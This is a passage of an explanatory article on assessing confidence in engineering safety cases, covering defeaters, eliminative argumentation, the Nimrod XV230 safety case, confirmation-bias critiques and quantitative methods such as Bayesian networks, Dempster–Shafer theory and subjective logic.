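Littlewood and Wright concede that some of these beliefs look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts' beliefs would produce the effect. The effect also depends on the claim, since failure-free testing can never reduce confidence that the pfd is exactly zero, because a perfect system always passes. The example still gives assessors a reason to estimate the chance of success before they see a result. If they expected a sound verification to fail, they should check the specification before they count success in the system's favour.

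### How well people judge evidence

All these calculations need probabilities that usually come from expert judgment. Psychologists have found that people often handle such probabilities badly. In a well-known experiment, participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had been concerned with social justice as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The first cannot be more likely than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

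Bloomfield and Rushby favour a more recent interpretation, that people asked about probability instead judge the weight of evidence. Linda's description supports the "feminist" part of "feminist bank teller" but doesn't support "bank teller" alone. If this interpretation is right, confirmation measures fit people's natural ability to weigh evidence.

That would only partly reassure a safety assessor, who also needs the probability. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease, but when people are asked for this probability, their average answer is 85%. They may have correctly sensed that a positive result is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds by ten. A doctor or regulator who acted on the 85% would still make a serious mistake.

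Words such as "confident" are ambiguous. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Bloomfield and Rushby reduce this ambiguity by attaching numbers to a verbal scale, with 0.9 for "confident" and 0.99 for "very confident". However, assessors can apply the scale consistently and still be overconfident.

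Checking by other experts may not cure overconfidence either. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of physicists' estimates of constants such as the speed of light and the charge on the electron. For more than a century, physicists overstated the accuracy of their estimates, even though rivals around the world were measuring the same constants.

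## How doubts are recorded, answered or accepted

Many safety engineers guard against overconfidence by writing down specific reasons for doubt, called defeaters, and recording how they dealt with each one. Under the strictest rule, which is binary, nobody may rely on a claim until someone has answered every doubt about it. But engineers may also make graded judgments, either by counting the answered doubts to measure confidence or by leaving some doubts unanswered because the risk is small.

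### What a doubt can attack

The philosopher John Pollock introduced the distinction between rebutting defeaters, which attack a conclusion, and undercutting defeaters, which attack the inference to it. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) applied this distinction to safety cases in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*. They also took the idea of an undermining defeater, which attacks the premises, from Henry Prakken.

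Toulmin's argument that Harry is British because he was born in Bermuda can illustrate the three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is that Harry has renounced his citizenship, which would make the conclusion false. An undercutting defeater is that both his parents were aliens, in which case his birth in Bermuda didn't make him British, though he may have gained citizenship later by living in the United Kingdom. An undermining defeater is that he was born in London, which would make the premise false, although he may well be British.

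The tests of the shutdown software could face the same three kinds of doubt:

| Kind of defeater | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The software made three wrong decisions in its first 1,000 real demands |
| Undercutting | The inference | Simulated temperatures rise more smoothly than real ones |
| Undermining | The evidence | The testers used an old version of the software |

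Undermining and undercutting defeaters both remove a claim's support, though the claim may still be true. The right response depends on the kind of defeater. If the software really made three wrong decisions, the engineers have to change it or weaken the claim. If the testers used an old version, repeating the tests on the current one may be enough.

### Doubts about a positive case

Engineers can build a positive case for the top claim and then attach doubts to it, or they can build the whole case by refuting doubts. Assurance 2.0 favours positive cases. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, let anyone attach a defeater to any part of the diagram, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Every claim, including the claim a defeater makes, is true, false or unsupported. The main rules are:

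- A claim is true if its side-claim and all its subclaims are true. Otherwise it is unsupported.
- An ordinary defeater makes its target unsupported unless the defeater is false, in which case it has no effect.
- An exact defeater states the negation of its target. If the defeater is true, the target is false, and if the defeater is false, the target is true. If the defeater is unsupported, so is the target.

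Take the side-claim in the shutdown case that there are no other hazards. A reviewer suspects that a slow software response and a slow breaker could together exceed the two-second limit for the rods to start falling. The values might change as follows:

| Event | Reviewer's defeater | Side-claim | Top claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers complete the case | None yet | True | True |
| Reviewer raises the doubt about delays | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
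| Records show delays of 1.5 seconds in the software and 1 second in the breakers | True | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Engineers find that the breaker records are for an older model | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Tests and analysis show that the installed breakers open within 0.3 seconds | False | True | True |

The top claim loses its support as soon as the reviewer raises the doubt, before anyone has investigated it. When the records confirm the doubt, the top claim keeps the same value, but the doubt no longer needs investigation and the engineers have to revise the argument, and perhaps the system.

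The engineers then attach a defeater to the reviewer's defeater, pointing out that the breaker records are for an older model. This removes the support for the reviewer's doubt but doesn't restore the side-claim, because discrediting the records doesn't show that the delay is safe. To restore the side-claim, the engineers need an exact defeater, which states that the two delays together cannot exceed two seconds. The measured limit for the installed breakers supports this, since it brings the total to 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.8 seconds.

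Under Bloomfield and colleagues' rules, an ordinary defeater can only make its target unsupported, and it takes an exact defeater or strong contrary evidence to make the target false. They sometimes describe refutation more loosely, as if any sound defeater aimed at another defeater would refute it.

These rules put the burden of proof on the people defending the case, because a doubt can block a claim without any evidence, but removing it takes a good deal of evidence. Someone still has to judge whether a doubt is relevant to its target, because the software doesn't interpret the words. The software also treats each reasoning step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to having reviewers tick a box for each step they accept, because a defeater records the reason for an objection. One drawback is that an unexamined step looks the same in the diagram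 as one that ten reviewers have examined and accepted.

Engineers can keep refuted defeaters in the case as commentary, so later reviewers with the same question can find the answer. GSN has a similar extension for recording challenges, but it has no "unsupported" value. It marks refuted claims with a large X, and experts judge how the refutation affects the rest of the argument.

### Why a false subclaim doesn't refute the claim above it

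Evidence can also contradict the claim it was meant to support. Suppose that much longer tests show that the shutdown software makes a wrong decision on one demand in 15,000. The subclaim that it does so on fewer than one in 20,000 is then false. But if the breakers stick on only one demand in 50,000, the total is

1/15,000 + 0 + 1/50,000 ≈ 0.000087

This is below the limit of 0.0001, so the top claim is still true. The engineers could repair the argument by loosening the limit for the software and tightening the one for the breakers, if the evidence supports both changes.

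If a subclaim or the side-claim of a deductive step is false, the claim it supports may still be true. Concluding that the claim is false would be the fallacy of "denying the antecedent", so Bloomfield and colleagues mark it as unsupported. The exception is a claim equivalent to its subclaims taken together, as "all the breakers work" is equivalent to a list of claims that each breaker works. Here a single false subclaim does refute the claim, but the user has to express this with an exact defeater because the software can't recognise the equivalence.

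A regulator would normally refuse to approve a reactor whether the top claim was false or unsupported. The difference matters more to the engineers, who may be able to support an unsupported claim with a better argument but have to change the system or claim less if the claim is false.

### A case made of refuted doubts

In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed that scientists establish a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed this idea into eliminative argumentation, in which engineers start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it. In the shutdown case, they would start from "the system fails on at least one demand in 10,000". They would have to refute three possible reasons for this failure rate: the software makes wrong decisions too often, the program can halt, and the breakers stick too often.

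That would be enough only if the list of reasons is complete. If C is the original top claim and D₁ to D₃ are the reasons it might be false, the argument needs the premise

not C → (D₁ or D₂ or D₃)

If each reason is the negation of one of the positive case's subclaims, S₁ to S₃, this premise is logically equivalent to

(S₁ and S₂ and S₃) → C

This is the same step as in the positive case and depends on the same side-claim that there are no other hazards. Goodenough and colleagues accept that engineers will never identify every defeater, just as they are unlikely to identify every hazard. Eliminative argumentation therefore does not make the reasoning more certain, though it may encourage people to look harder for ways the system could fail.

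The three-valued rules don't fully capture this kind of argument. In an ordinary step, false premises don't make the conclusion false, so even after the engineers refuted all three reasons, the claim that the system is unsafe would be unsupported, not false. To show that it is false, they would also need to state that an unsafe system must have at least one of the three faults.

In 2023 Laure Millet and colleagues applied eliminative argumentation to the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Bloomfield and Rushby cite this application as a success. Engineers can also use the method in Assurance 2.0 by attaching an exact defeater near the top of a case and then refuting it.

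### Counting the answered doubts

Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by the number of doubts, or "defeaters", that engineers have eliminated. If engineers have eliminated i of n known defeaters, the "Baconian probability" of the claim is i/n. The measure comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. The fraction means "i out of n" and should not be simplified or converted to a percentage. A score of 0/4 means that engineers have not yet eliminated any of four defeaters, but the claim may still be very likely to be true.

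Their example is a small program made of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an "egregious" error, meaning one that causes a failure every time the block runs. A single successful test runs blocks 1, 2 and 4. There are eight defeaters:

- Four rebutting defeaters, one for each block that might contain an error. The test eliminates three of them.
- One undercutting defeater, that successful runs of all the blocks might not imply the claim. A proof eliminates it, because the implication follows from the definition of an egregious error.
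- Three undermining defeaters. The testers may have misjudged whether the program passed, the results may belong to another version, or the record of which blocks ran may be wrong. Nobody has eliminated any of these.

The score is therefore 4/8.

An ordinary probability can make the test's effect look smaller. If each block has a one in 1,000 chance of containing an egregious error, the probability that the program has none is 0.999⁴, or about 99.6%, before any test. The test raises it only to 99.9%. The Baconian score, counting only rebutting defeaters, rises from 0/4 to 3/4. Goodenough and colleagues find the score more informative because it reflects how much the engineers have checked. But someone deciding whether to use the program also needs to know how likely it is to be faulty, which the score doesn't measure.

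The score also depends on how the engineers divide up the doubts. The program has only two paths, and the test covers one of them. If the engineers argue about paths instead of blocks, the score for rebutting defeaters is 1/2 instead of 3/4, even though the test still leaves only block 3 untested. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that this makes scores from different arguments impossible to compare.

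They also acknowledge that some defeaters are more likely or more important than others, but leave that problem for later work. A simple count gives a probable fatal error the same weight as a remote possibility. Each doubt is also counted as either eliminated or not. If the doubt is that more than one failure occurred in 15,000 tests, a run of 15,000 successful tests eliminates it, and another 15,000 successes add nothing to the score.

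Developers could raise the score by adding easy doubts. If they added twelve trivial doubts to the 4/8 example and resolved them all, the score would rise to 16/20, although they would have learned almost nothing. If a conscientious reviewer instead found twelve serious doubts that nobody had yet answered, the score would fall to 4/20, so the more thorough search would produce the lower score.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes recording the reason for each doubt, the assumptions behind it and its potential impact. Engineers should also explain why they dismissed a doubt, so that reviewers can check their reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies doubts found in published safety cases. The taxonomy could help reviewers notice missing doubts, but its value to users has not yet been tested.

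Engineers also disagree about what resolving a doubt achieves. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, describe two views. On the deductive view, resolving a doubt returns the argument to where it was before anyone raised it. On the other view, finding and resolving the doubt should increase confidence. The two views are compatible if the deductive view is about whether the argument is sound and the other is about how strongly to believe it. A serious investigation that could have exposed a fault, but didn't, is some evidence that the system is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how plausible the doubt was and how good the investigation was, so it can't be measured by counting resolved doubts.

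Diemert and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The most common ways of assessing confidence were reviews, defeaters and checklists. Participants preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about numerical ones. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the results may not represent the whole field.

### Accepting the doubts that remain

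If engineers can't eliminate a defeater, such as a system sometimes failing at low temperatures, Goodenough and colleagues say they can either repair the system or restrict the claim to temperatures above freezing. Assurance 2.0 also lets them accept the defeater as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explains that a case in Assurance 2.0 is incomplete until the team has dismissed or accepted every potential defeater. The paper also recommends a way to find the most significant doubts and address them first, because new threats may appear after deployment.

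To accept a residual doubt, engineers have to consider the chance that they are wrong to dismiss it and the worst consequences if they are. Bloomfield and Rushby grade the resulting risk against a "threshold for concern":

| Grade | Meaning | Acceptable in a finished case? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt exceeds the threshold | No |
| Minor | A single doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Only if manageable |
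| Manageable | A group of minor doubts is below the threshold, given their number and combined severity | Yes |
| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind are together below the threshold | Yes |

Suppose a static analysis tool cannot determine whether certain statements might make the shutdown program halt. An engineer examines each one and dismisses it as a false alarm, with a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the project tolerates at most a 2% chance that any dismissal is wrong, ten dismissals are acceptable because that chance is at most 1%, but a hundred are not because it could be as high as 10%, or about 9.5% if the mistakes are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly write of such reviews that "10 might be OK, but not 100". Warnings about programming style, by contrast, might be negligible however many there are.

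Someone therefore has to add up the minor doubts across the whole system. If ten suppliers each accept ten doubts like these, every supplier is within the limit but the system as a whole exceeds it.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't set a general threshold for accepting a doubt. Once engineers have accepted one, the logical assessment treats it as false, as if they had refuted it. This turns a graded judgment about risk into a pass, much as happens when assessors accept a piece of evidence. A top claim marked "true" may therefore depend on known but tolerated problems, and a decision-maker who sees only the verdict won't know how many there are.

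### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the Nimrod safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract from Haddon-Cave's 2009 review in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

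The review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, criticises BAE Systems for leaving 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire near the hot pipe, was in both groups, so we can't add the two shares to find how much of the work was unfinished. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly.

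Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, a single open hazard would have left the top claim unsupported. But this would have helped only if the people signing off the case had seen the true status of the hazards. A count of closed hazards would have been a poor substitute, because BAE Systems could have raised it by closing many other hazards without ever assessing H73.

Haddon-Cave also blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Bruxelles2 (2009) reported his finding that this assumption had reduced the safety case to paperwork and box-ticking. The flying record was relevant evidence about the aircraft's overall safety, but it didn't show what would happen if fuel leaked near the hot pipe.

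### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

The Nimrod safety case became an important example for critics of the safety case approach. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe.

Leveson is probably the best-known critic of safety cases, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) and other papers. Hawkins lists confirmation bias first among her objections. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't.

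The bias might also affect regulators. In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes* (2014), Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that safety cases lead regulators to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why the engineers who assess civil aircraft "don't suffer from it in spades" if the problem is so serious. These engineers also review evidence from manufacturers who want approval, but they mostly work from prescribed requirements.

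In a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), one contributor discussed Leveson's claim that regulators are more likely to accept an unsafe system on the basis of a safety case than when they check that developers have carried out specific safety measures. The contributor allowed that this might be true but objected to calling it confirmation bias. Another message in the thread reported that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regulation, and that assessors treat it in much the same way. If that is typical, the format may matter less than Leveson believes. But it is one engineer's experience, and it doesn't show whether safety cases bias the people who write them.

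Some defenders of safety cases accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections because they rest on false premises, such as the belief that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further, citing research that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

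As a safeguard, Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to raise doubts, called defeaters, about their own case and investigate them vigorously. This should help, but developers who strongly believe in their system may raise only the doubts they expect to answer. Independent reviewers are more likely to raise uncomfortable doubts, provided they have the time and authority.

Opinions also differ on whether reviewers should see the developers' earlier doubts. Seeing them can save time and show that the developers considered other points of view. But reviewers who read every doubt together with its answer may start to think like the developers, as Leveson feared. Bloomfield and colleagues quote Natarajan Shankar's view that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate", and their software can hide the defeaters from reviewers. As a compromise, reviewers could write down their own doubts first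 and then compare them with the developers' list.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", to remind people that the purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* gives his definition of a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP levels". He also wanted the documents to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". The new name could discourage people from assuming that an aircraft is "safe anyway", but they can look for confirmation that risks are under control as selectively as for confirmation of safety.

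The British government accepted 80 of the Nimrod review's 84 recommendations but rejected its proposed new name for safety cases, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The authority's manual for air system safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, keeps the old name and includes a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case.

Risk cases have since reappeared in proposals for frontier AI models, where reviewers would read them alongside safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that they were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That history is a good reason to define the term carefully, but it is weaker evidence against a second document, because the ministry rejected a replacement for the safety case rather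 than an independent challenge to it.

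## Putting a number on confidence in the whole argument

Even after engineers have refuted or accepted every doubt, a decision-maker may want to know how likely the top claim is to be true. Many researchers have tried to calculate this. They usually start with an assessor's confidence in each piece of evidence, expressed as a probability, and work upwards one reasoning step at a time. The hard part is deciding how to combine confidence in several subclaims into confidence in the claim they support.

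### Multiplying confidence or adding up doubts

A deductive step needs all of its subclaims. If the doubts about them are independent, the chance that all of them are true is the product of their separate probabilities. If the doubts may be related, the assessor can add them up instead, where doubt is one minus confidence. With confidence c₁ to cₙ in the subclaims, the two rules are

c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

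1 − [(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + … + (1 − cₙ)]

with zero in place of any negative result. Like the sum of the hazards' chances in the shutdown case, the sum of the doubts is an upper limit, so the second rule is the more cautious. With that case's three subclaims and side-claim at 95% each, it gives 80%, compared with 81% for the product.

The results are much lower for a large case. If an argument has 100 parts and the assessor is 99% confident in each, the product is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The doubts add up to 100%, so the second rule gives no confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both rules, but found that confidence in the top claim was always very low and that the shape of the argument hardly affected it. These results are lower limits, since a top claim can be true even if one of its subclaims is false. A result of zero therefore doesn't mean that the system is unsafe, but it doesn't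 help anyone decide whether to use it.

Under both rules, engineers can also raise the calculated confidence by deleting evidence. Suppose that tests and static analysis each give 90% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code. The product is 81%, so removing the static analysis would raise the calculated confidence to 90%. In the argument with 100 parts, removing half of them would raise the product from 37% to 61%. But removing necessary parts leaves gaps in the argument, and removing extra support should lower confidence. The formula treats both cases the same way because it uses only the probabilities, not the reasons for including each part.

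### Modelling dependence with a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network models how the facts depend on one another instead of assuming that they are independent. Each node stands for an uncertain fact, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first affects the probability of the second. The assessor fills in a table of probabilities for each node, and software calculates how learning one fact changes the probabilities of the others.

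Bloomfield and Rushby give an example about testing. The developers write both the software and the test oracle, which determines the correct responses, from the same specification. The assessor's probabilities are:

| Fact | Probability |
|---|---|
| The specification is correct | 99% |
| The software is correct | 99% if the specification is correct, 50% if not |
| The oracle is correct | 95% if the specification is correct, 2% if not |
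| Correct software passes its tests | 100% with a correct oracle, 50% with a bad one |
| Faulty software passes its tests | 5% with a correct oracle, 30% with a bad one |

The software can be faulty and still pass in two ways, depending on whether the specification is correct:

0.99 × 0.01 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.30) ≈ 0.0006

0.01 × 0.50 × (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.30) ≈ 0.0015

The total probability that the software is faulty and passes the tests is about 0.0021. Before the tests, the probability that it was faulty was 0.0149, so faulty software passes about 14% of the time. If the assessor had treated the oracle's errors as independent of the software's, this figure would have been only 6.5%. Dependence raises it because a wrong specification makes both the software and the oracle more likely to be wrong, and a bad oracle is more likely to pass faulty software.

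By the same calculation, a pass raises confidence that the software is correct from 98.5% to 99.8%. After a failure, the software still has a 68% chance of being correct, largely because a bad oracle rejects half of all correct programs.

Bloomfield and Rushby then add a node for whether the specification is easy to test against. They report that testing only against such specifications would reduce the chance of faulty software passing from 33% to 13%, but the probabilities they print give 14% and 8%. Their reported results fit a table in which a bad oracle passes about 86% of faulty programs, not 30%. Their recommendation still holds, and they say that they "plucked" their inputs "from the air" as an illustration. But the mismatch shows how easy it is to make an error in even a small network. A real safety case would need far more numbers, since the table for a yes-or-no fact that depends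 on ten others has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, rows.

Someone also has to draw the network by hand, because an argument diagram doesn't show which facts share a cause. Some researchers instead generate it automatically from the argument, but Bloomfield and Rushby object that this adds the complexity of a Bayesian network without its main benefit. They recommend networks only for steps whose subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways.

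### Telling ignorance from conflicting evidence

An assessor might assign a claim a probability of 50% because there is no evidence about it, or because there is a lot of evidence on both sides. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting the assessor leave some belief uncommitted.

Suppose a noisy sensor is reading a traffic light. The assessor assigns 0.5 to green, 0.2 to "yellow or green", 0.1 to red and 0.2 to "any of the three". Belief in a statement is the total assigned to it and to anything that implies it, so belief in green is 0.5. The plausibility of a statement is one minus the belief in its negation. The negation of green is "red or yellow", which has a belief of 0.1, so the plausibility of green is 0.9. The gap between 0.5 and 0.9 measures how much the sensor reading leaves undecided about whether the light is green.

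Dempster's rule combines evidence from two independent sources. It multiplies each amount from one source by each amount from the other and assigns the product to the possibilities that both leave open. It discards the products of contradictory amounts and scales up the rest so that they total one. If one source gives a claim a belief of 0.8, the other gives it 0.6, and neither counts against it, the uncommitted part shrinks to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and belief rises to 0.92.

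The rule can fail badly when sources conflict. Suppose one sensor assigns 0.99 to red and 0.01 to yellow, and another assigns 0.99 to green and 0.01 to yellow. Yellow is the only colour to which both sensors assign any belief, so scaling raises its belief to 1, even though each sensor assigned it only 0.01. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that nobody has settled the details.

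Audun Jøsang's subjective logic is a related method. An opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, explain how to calculate an opinion from r observations in favour of the claim and s against it:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

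disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a conventional weight that determines how quickly uncertainty falls as evidence accumulates. To get an ordinary probability, the assessor adds a share of the uncertainty, usually half, to the belief.

| Observations | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 49 for, 49 against | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
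| 8 for, none against | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 98 for, none against | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The first two rows have the same probability, but in the first case the engineers should collect evidence, and in the second they should find out why the evidence conflicts.

Herd and colleagues want to give every part of a GSN diagram a precise meaning in subjective logic, so that software could calculate confidence throughout the argument. The calculation pools evidence when several independent sources support the same claim. It uses a version of "and" when a claim needs all of its subclaims, and a version of "or" when any one is enough. Each link also has two opinions, one on whether the claim would hold if the premise were true and one on whether it would hold if the premise were false. This separates doubt about a premise from doubt about the reasoning step.

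In an example from Herd and colleagues, three pieces of evidence support a small argument, and each link has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when its premise is true. Even complete belief in all the evidence gives the top claim a belief of only 0.86, with the rest uncertain. With more realistic evidence, the top claim has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the rules for pooling evidence and for "and" and "or" require independent evidence. Engineers often don't have this, for example when several measurements come from the same dataset. Larger arguments also need many more opinions about links.

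### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

A method for calculating confidence can rest on respectable mathematics and still be a poor guide to safety cases. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposed methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), and published a journal version in 2017. Five of the proposals used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages.

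Most of the researchers had supported their proposals only with an example that gave a plausible answer. One team had run an experiment with 31 master's students, but used the same experiment to set the method's parameters and to assess the method. Another had presented its method to 21 safety experts and then surveyed them. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not test whether it would.

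Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples and then altered them. They kept the original weights and rules where possible, so nobody could accuse them of misusing a method. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve proposals. The other three lacked a worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce and usefully alter.

One counterexample used a Dempster–Shafer method that scores how well the evidence supports a claim. In a version with 21 hazards, the safety claim scored 0.801. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence about one hazard nearly worthless, lowering its score from 0.80 to 0.05, the safety claim's score fell only to 0.765, and the method still rated the argument acceptable. They then redescribed nineteen of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The safety claim's score dropped to 0.079,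 and the argument became unacceptable. Engineers often have some freedom in how they divide up hazards, and in this example that choice determined whether the method rated the argument acceptable.

Another counterexample used a Bayesian network for the claim that a system is safe because its designers have eliminated two hazards. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence that the list of hazards was complete:

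| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

Someone almost certain that the list was incomplete would have little reason to be 86% confident in the system. A third method, which uses a questionnaire, could assign very high confidence to a hazard log that one incompetent engineer had compiled and another had checked, if they worked independently and had records of attending training.

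Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service. They did not conclude that the underlying theories of probability were wrong. A method might be accurate on average despite a few strange results, but its supporters would need experiments or historical studies to show this.

### Matching the rule to the reasoning step

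In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product and the sum of doubts for general use. Their new method treats doubt about a claim as a set of possible situations where the claim is false, each with its own probability. Every subclaim eliminates some of these situations. Logically, all the subclaims must still be true, but the rule for calculating confidence depends on how the eliminated situations are divided among them.

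Subclaims are diverse if they eliminate doubts by different means, as testing and static analysis do for unreachable code. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%. If their mistakes are independent, a doubt remains only when both methods miss it, so the doubts multiply:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

The combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by the assessor's confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse enough. If that is 90%, the result is just under 90%. They conclude that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak, but the result is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so the engineers could again gain confidence by deleting evidence. Even if the side-claim is false, the tests may still justify 95% confidence, and allowing for this would give 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

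Subclaims are partitioned if each covers a separate set of situations, such as one hazard or one operating condition. Here the rule is a weighted average, where the weights are shares of the total risk. Suppose that 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both together. If confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the average is

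0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905

Multiplying by 99% confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete gives 89.6%.

If the weights are the chances of each situation arising, this average is the chance that the system copes with whichever one arises. It shouldn't be read as confidence that all three subclaims are true. An assessor who is only 80% confident in the third can't be more than 80% confident in all three together, and if the doubts were independent, the chance that all three are true would be 68%. Averaging 100 equally important parts at 99% likewise gives 99%, but if the top claim is that all 100 are true and the doubts are independent, the old answer of 37% is correct.

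Subclaims are contained if one covers everything another covers. The smaller one adds nothing, so the rule takes the highest confidence. If testing at 95% covered every doubt that static analysis at 90% covered, the result would be 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby see little practical use for such arguments, except as a cautious limit when engineers can't show that diverse methods are independent.

Subclaims are cumulative if each depends on the success of the ones before it. An operator's plan for a fault might require monitoring to detect it, engineers to repair it once detected, and technicians to install the repair in time. If the chance of detection is 90%, the chance of repair after detection is 89%, and the chance of installation after repair is 95%, the plan works with probability

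0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.76

This still multiplies probabilities, but they are conditional, so the stages need not be independent. Bloomfield and Rushby use it for an argument about taking a dangerous AI function out of service.

They also apply all the rules to one example, with three subclaims at 90%, 85% and 80%:

| Rule | Calculated confidence |
|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 55% |
| Product | 61.2% |
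| Cumulative (second subclaim 89% given the first; third 95% given both) | 76.1% |
| Partitioned, with equal weights | 85% |
| Partitioned, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
| Contained | 90% |
| Diverse | 99.7% |

The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, so the choice of rule can matter far more than a few percentage points of confidence in a subclaim. A developer who wants a high figure has a motive to call subclaims diverse. Reviewers therefore need to check the reasons for each choice as carefully as the evidence.

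### The reply to Graydon and Holloway

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, mainly because assessors use it only after judging the argument logically sound. Assessors would reject a subclaim with almost no support before calculating anything, so nineteen strong subclaims could not hide it. In the hazard list example, the method multiplies confidence in the other subclaims by confidence in the side-claim about the list. If confidence in the other subclaims is 90%, the result is 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%, 76.5% when it is 85%, and 0.09% when it is 0.1%, though in the last case assessors would already have rejected the argument.

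This answers the extreme cases well but moderate cases less well. Suppose nineteen equally weighted subclaims are at 99% and one is at 90%, which the assessors consider just good enough. The average is 98.6%, which hides the weak subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby say that numbers can help reviewers find such subclaims, but only if reviewers look at the individual figures as well as the total.

Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss the objection that the result depends on how engineers divide up the subclaims. Two equally weighted subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the engineers replace the first with ten smaller ones, all at 95%, the equally weighted average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because partitions usually follow natural divisions and each smaller test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole. A better answer is that, under their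 own formula, the average stays at 72.5% if the ten parts share the weight of the subclaim they replace. However, the assessors then have to estimate the weights.

Three colleagues challenged some of Bloomfield and Rushby's descriptions and derivations before publication, but the report contains no independent trial of the method. The report also doesn't show that different assessors would reach similar figures, or that systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby still call the method an additional tool in the version they submitted for online publication in March 2026.

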